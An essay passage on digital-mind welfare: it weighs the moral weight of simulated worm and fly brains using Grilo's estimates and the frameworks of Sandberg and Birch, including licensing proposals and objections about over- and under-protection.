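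But Grilo uses the square root of neuron count for animals, which gives small animals a lot of welfare per neuron, while he makes digital minds' welfare proportional to computation, as if the exponent were 1. Suppose we spend the dollar on simulated worms instead, and allow each neuron as many operations as Grilo allows a neuron in a human brain. The dollar buys about 38,000 worm-years. If each simulated worm were fully happy and had a living worm's welfare range, an exponent of 0.5 would make this worth 2.2 QALYs, and the gap would shrink from 530 million to about 31,000.

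The exponent now hardly affects the result, because both sides consist mainly of worms. The comparison is between 5 billion animal-years and 38,000, and the larger number depends on how saving lives affects farmland and how farmland affects soil animals. Grilo has since said that he is very uncertain whether soil animals have good or bad lives, and whether more farmland means fewer of them. If exactly one of his two guesses is wrong, the effect on soil animals is harmful.

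Grilo's hardware prices are out of date, but this matters much less. Nvidia released its more energy-efficient B100 chip a year after the date he used. He cites a trend in which the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that trend holds, a dollar in October 2026 would buy about 2.6 times as much as in November 2023, which would reduce his original gap to about 200 million and the gap for simulated worms to about 12,000. He also cites an estimate that chips can become only 50 to 1,000 times as energy-efficient before they reach physical limits, so cheaper computing alone may never close either gap.

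The comparison is also about paying for more happy minds, which is an expensive way to improve digital welfare. If a simulation that might suffer is already running, changing a few lines of its code could cost almost nothing.

### Acting without an answer

The philosopher Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 report on copying brains, suggests a default that doesn't require a numerical moral weight. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he proposes that we should assume an emulation could have whatever mental properties the original animal has, and treat it accordingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that the suffering of an emulated person is as bad as that of a real person.

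Under this default, a simulation gets the same moral weight as the animal it copies. Someone who uses an exponent of 0.5 to give a living fly a weight of 1.3 in 1,000 would give its emulation the same weight, however many units the emulation has. Likewise, a perfect copy of a worm would give no cause for concern to someone who thinks worms feel nothing.

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) calls a system a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. He calls a system an "investigation priority" if it falls short of this standard but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and if human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions. He classes adult insects as sentience candidates, and nematodes and insect larvae as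 investigation priorities.

Birch applies this to emulations. On current evidence, a full emulation of *C. elegans* wouldn't be a sentience candidate, because the worm itself isn't one. A neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect would be a candidate if it behaved in the ways that made the living insect one. He accepts that sentience might depend on finer detail than behaviour requires, but thinks we shouldn't rely on that being true.

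He also thinks we can take an emulation's behaviour at face value, unlike a chatbot's, because an emulated fly hasn't learned from human writing what people find convincing, as a language model has. This holds only for behaviour that comes from the copied nervous system, not for behaviour a programmer has trained into the emulation.

Birch argues that precautions should depend on markers of sentience and warns against using brain size, so neuron counts play no part in deciding which beings are candidates for sentience. He would leave citizens' panels to decide which precautions are proportionate. This avoids having to choose an exponent for converting neuron counts into moral weight, but a panel would still need some idea of how much a fly matters to decide how much a laboratory should spend on protecting one.

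### The worm models and the 2026 fly

In 2014 OpenWorm put an early model of the worm's nervous system into a Lego robot, with sonar in place of the worm's sense of touch and electric motors in place of its muscles. According to Birch, the robot stopped when something stimulated its nose and moved forward when its food sensor was active, though nobody had programmed these responses individually.

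Under the strict definition of emulation, Sandberg's default doesn't cover such a robot, because the robot didn't come close to reproducing the worm's neural activity. It doesn't cover BAAIWorm either, which has 136 neurons and one behaviour. But Sandberg has also put the idea more broadly, telling Gizmodo that an emulated system could have the mental processes of "what you're trying to emulate", which could cover failed attempts too. On Birch's approach, neither worm model is a sentience candidate, and the case for making either a priority for investigation is weak. The living worm is a much better subject for that research.

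The fly is a harder case because living adult flies are candidates for sentience. Eon's virtual fly can't learn and lacks most of the sensors that detect injury, so it doesn't show the behaviour that made flies candidates, and it fails Birch's test for now. Under the broad reading of Sandberg's default, though, Eon should already treat it as it would treat a living fly.

Birch also holds that regulation should run ahead of the risks current technology poses and take account of where the technology may credibly go. This applies to the fly model, because modellers could soon add a nerve cord and learning to it. Birch proposes licences, with a published code of practice, for companies whose work creates even a small risk of producing a sentience candidate. Eon would plausibly need a licence, and so might any company that adds injury and learning to a whole-fly model, even if it only wants to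 study walking.

Birch also discusses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal for a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial experience. Such a ban could cover neuron-by-neuron emulations only of sentience candidates, which would include flies but not worms. Birch thinks the ban deserves discussion but wants more moderate options considered too. Research on emulations might teach us a lot about living nervous systems and eventually replace some animal experiments.

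### Would these rules protect too much?

Critics can object that Sandberg's default, read broadly, protects almost any program labeled as a simulated animal. A student who runs a 302-unit network on a laptop would have to treat it like a worm, even if its only activity is two touch neurons firing. The three-unit toy model would also be protected if its programmer had intended it as a first attempt at simulating a fly. Such rules would slow research and could discredit concern for simulations before anyone builds one that deserves it.

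Rules that protect simulated flies as much as living ones could also harm living animals. Suppose that, if flies are sentient, a crude model of one has a 1% chance of feeling what a living fly would feel. Its expected weight is then a hundredth of a living fly's, whatever exponent we use. Replacing more than one hour of injury to a living fly with 100 hours of the same injury in simulation would reduce expected suffering, but these rules would forbid it.

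Sandberg can reply that treating a model like an animal doesn't always require much. Laws in many countries give flies no protection in experiments, and some precautions for software take little effort. A programmer could switch off the damage sensors when an experiment doesn't need them, or avoid leaving thousands of copies running overnight. These precautions are reasonable for a whole-fly model, but even a small effort seems wasted on the toy model.

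Birch's approach avoids most of this overprotection but can give a simulation too little protection. Shiu's brain model had no body in 2024, so it couldn't guard a wound or walk away from heat, whatever was happening inside it. A far more faithful model without a body would fail a behavioural test for the same reason. The evidence would have to come from the activity of its simulated neurons instead. A laboratory could check whether simulated damage produces the same lasting changes in dopamine, learning and arousal as in a living fly, and give the model more protection as more of those systems work.
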